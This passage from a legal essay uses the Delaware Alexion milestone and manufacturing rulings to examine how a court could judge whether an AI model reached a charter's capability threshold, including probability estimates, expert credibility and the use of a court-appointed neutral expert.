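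The other seven milestones were harder to value because nobody could know whether the drug would have reached them. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2025), Vice Chancellor Zurn followed Will's method in the J&J case and multiplied each payment by the probability that Alexion would have owed it.

The second milestone was worth $120 million and required Alexion to give the antibody to a patient in a late-stage trial for any one disease. Alexion was pursuing two diseases, and had estimated a 43 percent chance of getting that far with the first and 50 percent with the second. Adding those figures counts the cases where both succeed twice, so Zurn subtracted the overlap:

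0.43 + 0.50 − (0.43 × 0.50) = 0.715

A 71.5 percent chance of $120 million is worth $85.8 million. Alexion would not have had to pay until July 2025, so she discounted the $85.8 million at 3.58 percent a year to its December 2021 value of about $75.5 million. Applied to all seven milestones, the same method gave about $181 million before interest.

The calculation assumes that success in one disease is independent of success in the other. That is doubtful for a single antibody, but it hardly affected the award. The third milestone paid another $120 million if the drug got as far in both diseases, which on Zurn's assumption had a probability of 0.215. That probability and the probability of getting as far in at least one disease add up to 0.93. If the diseases were as closely linked as possible, the two probabilities would be 0.43 and 0.50, with the same sum. The assumption would matter much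 more if a judge had to decide whether one particular event was more likely than not.

Michael Kinch, the sellers' expert on antibody development, made a mistake with the same two milestones. He put the chance of reaching the second at 58.2 percent or more, and assumed that once the drug had reached it, the chance of reaching the third would be the same. He then used that probability as the overall chance of reaching the third, as though the second were certain. On his own assumptions, the low end of his estimate for the third should have been 0.582 × 0.582, or about 34 percent. Zurn explained the error with diagrams and an introductory probability textbook, and said it undermined Kinch's credibility.

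She also doubted Kinch because he had taken his figures from a database he built from public information, and he admitted that failed trials often go unreported. An AI expert who estimated a model's ability from published benchmark scores could have the same problem, since developers can choose which scores to publish.

Zurn preferred the estimates that Alexion's staff had made shortly before the disputed trial data arrived. She had earlier called Alexion's scoring method subjective and easy to manipulate, but these estimates came from people who knew the program well and had no reason at that point to want it canceled. She did not rely on the estimates Alexion made after the data arrived, which cut the chance of approval from 30 to 10 percent for one disease and from 34 to 10 percent for the other (Goodwin 2025).

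An AI company's forecasts could help the court in a similar way. Suppose its researchers had written, before training began, that the next model had a 40 percent chance of reaching the Threshold. The judge could start from that figure instead of choosing between the experts' guesses. With the 80 percent detection rate and 20 percent false-alarm rate used earlier, a positive test would raise the probability to 73 percent, enough for the stockholder to win.

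### The court-appointed expert

When Alexion bought Syntimmune, Syntimmune promised that its drug supplies complied "in all material respects" with the federal rules on good manufacturing practice. Alexion's own complaint was that several batches did not.

One of Syntimmune's contractors, AGC, replaced two small filters with one large one without adjusting the washing instructions or the flow rate, and a chemical leached from the filter into the antibody. AGC also used a purity test that missed much of the contamination. Another contractor, Patheon, moved vial filling to a room whose machine ran five times as fast, and particles appeared in the vials. Alexion's experts, Paul Marshall and David Elder, said the contractors had broken the manufacturing rules, which the sellers' experts, Patricia Gupta and Denis Boyle, denied.

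After hearing them at trial, Zurn appointed Robert Sharpnack under Rule 706. He worked for the FDA from 1972 to 2004, inspecting foreign factories and training other inspectors, and then became a consultant on manufacturing rules. Zurn (2026), in *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, called the procedural history of his appointment "surprisingly extensive". Her ruling does not deal with his fee.

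She asked him whether the batches "were manufactured in compliance in all material respects" with the applicable law, which was nearly the whole question under the contract. In his report of June 30, 2025, he concluded that the contractors had made several unapproved changes to the manufacturing process. Both sides then questioned him under oath and filed briefs about his conclusions.

The sellers asked Zurn to exclude the report. They said Sharpnack had little experience with antibodies of this kind, did not know the relevant regulations and had retreated from some of his conclusions under questioning. Zurn answered that the manufacturing problems were not specific to antibodies, and that she had not used his views on what the regulations meant. Citing Beard Research, she treated the remaining objections as mostly about how much weight to give the report rather than whether to admit it,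 and found no reason to give it less.

The sellers' best objection was that Sharpnack had copied one of Alexion's experts. Sharpnack had not received the laboratory records, so he had written that the purity test was unreliable "if Mr. Marshall's statements are accurate". Zurn replied that there were no results to check, since AGC had never properly established that the test suited the product. Syntimmune's co-founder asked for those results in 2019. A consultant told him the company had chosen not to pay for the work early on, and the co-founder wrote back, "I don't want to put this in writing".

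### How far Zurn followed Sharpnack

Zurn reached the same overall conclusion as Sharpnack, but she divided up the question she had given him.

| Question | Sharpnack's view | What Zurn did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the full rules for finished drugs apply to Patheon's vials? | Yes, because Syntimmune had ordered them for a Phase 2 trial | Agreed, after interpreting the rules herself |
| Did AGC handle the change of filter properly? | No, and it was "a significant issue" | Agreed, relying on AGC's records and FDA guidance |
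| Was AGC's purity test reliable? | No, if Marshall had described it correctly | Criticized the test but based the breach on the filter |
| Did Patheon assess the new filling room before using it? | No | Agreed, relying on Patheon's records |
| Were the failures "material"? | The contract's phrase is not a term that the FDA uses | Decided from Delaware case law and the harm to Alexion's plans |

Zurn did not cite Sharpnack's report in the passages where she found the breaches. She had also found errors in the sellers' evidence that anyone could check. Gupta had defended AGC with a version of its production instructions that took effect more than a year after the company made the batches. Boyle conceded under cross-examination that the study he relied on could not show how much contamination the purity test detected. Zurn might well have reached the same result without Sharpnack, although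 she wrote that she had decided the matter with his assistance.

She awarded Alexion about $11.1 million for replacing the batches. A further ruling in July raised this to about $12.0 million, according to *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Zurn, August 2026). Alexion had also sought about $375 million for the harm to the value of its purchase, but it disclosed its expert on that harm too late, and Zurn excluded him. Alexion recovered nothing on that claim because it had no other evidence of the amount. A stockholder could lose in the same way if its expert was still waiting for access to a model when the disclosure deadline passed, so it should ask for an extension before the deadline.

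### The technology-disputes statute

Section 346 of title 10 of the Delaware Code, passed in 2003, lets the Court of Chancery hear or mediate "technology disputes", including some claims for money alone that it could not otherwise hear. The definition covers software and other complex or scientific technology with commercial value, which would seem to include an AI model.

But the parties must have consented to the court's involvement, and the dispute must arise out of an agreement. A company that wanted to keep training would have no reason to consent after the stockholder sued. The stockholder could argue that the charter is an agreement, because Delaware judges read charters as contracts. The company could reply that the statute is about commercial deals, such as software licenses and equipment purchases, and that a suit over whether a company obeyed its charter is primarily about how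 the company governs itself. The company's reading seems better, though a drafter could strengthen the stockholder's case by putting an express consent in the charter.

The stockholder would lose little by not using section 346, because section 111 already lets the Court of Chancery enforce a charter. Section 346 does not give judges scientific training or create special rules for experts. It would be more useful for a separate contract between an AI company and a safety-minded investor, especially if the investor might sue only for money.

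### A neutral expert on AI

A judge deciding whether a model had reached the Threshold would have good reasons to follow Zurn's example. Each side chooses experts partly because it likes their opinions, so even honest witnesses can leave the judge with two extreme views. A neutral expert could also run a new test, with the parties' experts agreeing on the exercise, the number of novices and the grading before anyone saw the results. The losing side would then find it harder to attack the method. The company might give one neutral person fuller access than it would give its opponent's witnesses.

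Finding that person would be difficult. Sharpnack had left the FDA more than twenty years before his appointment and spent his career on rules that thousands of factories follow. Few people have tested the most advanced models for biological risk, and most of those people have worked for a developer or depend on developers for access. Some academics receive research money or free computing power from AI companies. Others have publicly campaigned for a pause in training, and the company would object to them.

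The judge could appoint two people instead. A laboratory biologist with no connection to AI could decide whether the novices had performed the exercise correctly, and Zurn's answer about antibodies suggests that general experience would be enough for that. The second person would have to get the model to perform at its best, which requires experience with language models. If every qualified tester has ties to a developer, the judge might have to accept one with ties to a competitor, or one who discloses the ties and lets both sides watch the work.

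A neutral expert could also take too long. The parties were already disputing Sharpnack's appointment in January 2025, and Zurn did not rule on the batches until May 2026. That delay was tolerable because the batches were already useless and only money was at stake, but an AI company could train several new models in sixteen months.

A more serious objection is that the judge might defer to the expert without admitting it. In a survey of American federal judges that Cecil and Willging published in 1993, those who had appointed experts said the outcome was almost always consistent with the expert's advice. The experts may simply have been right, or may have confirmed what other evidence showed, as Sharpnack may have done. But a judge who cannot follow the biology has little basis for rejecting the one witness neither side hired, and an appeals court would be unlikely to overturn a finding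 that rested on that witness. Version A would then work much like version C, except that the stockholders would not have approved the person making the decision.

Asking the expert a narrow question would reduce this danger. Zurn asked Sharpnack about compliance as a whole and then had to separate the legal issues from his answer. A judge in an AI case could ask how many novices in 100 complete a specified exercise with the model and without it, and how uncertain those figures are. The parties could use their own experts to challenge the answer, and the judge would still have to explain why the difference did or did not amount to substantial help.
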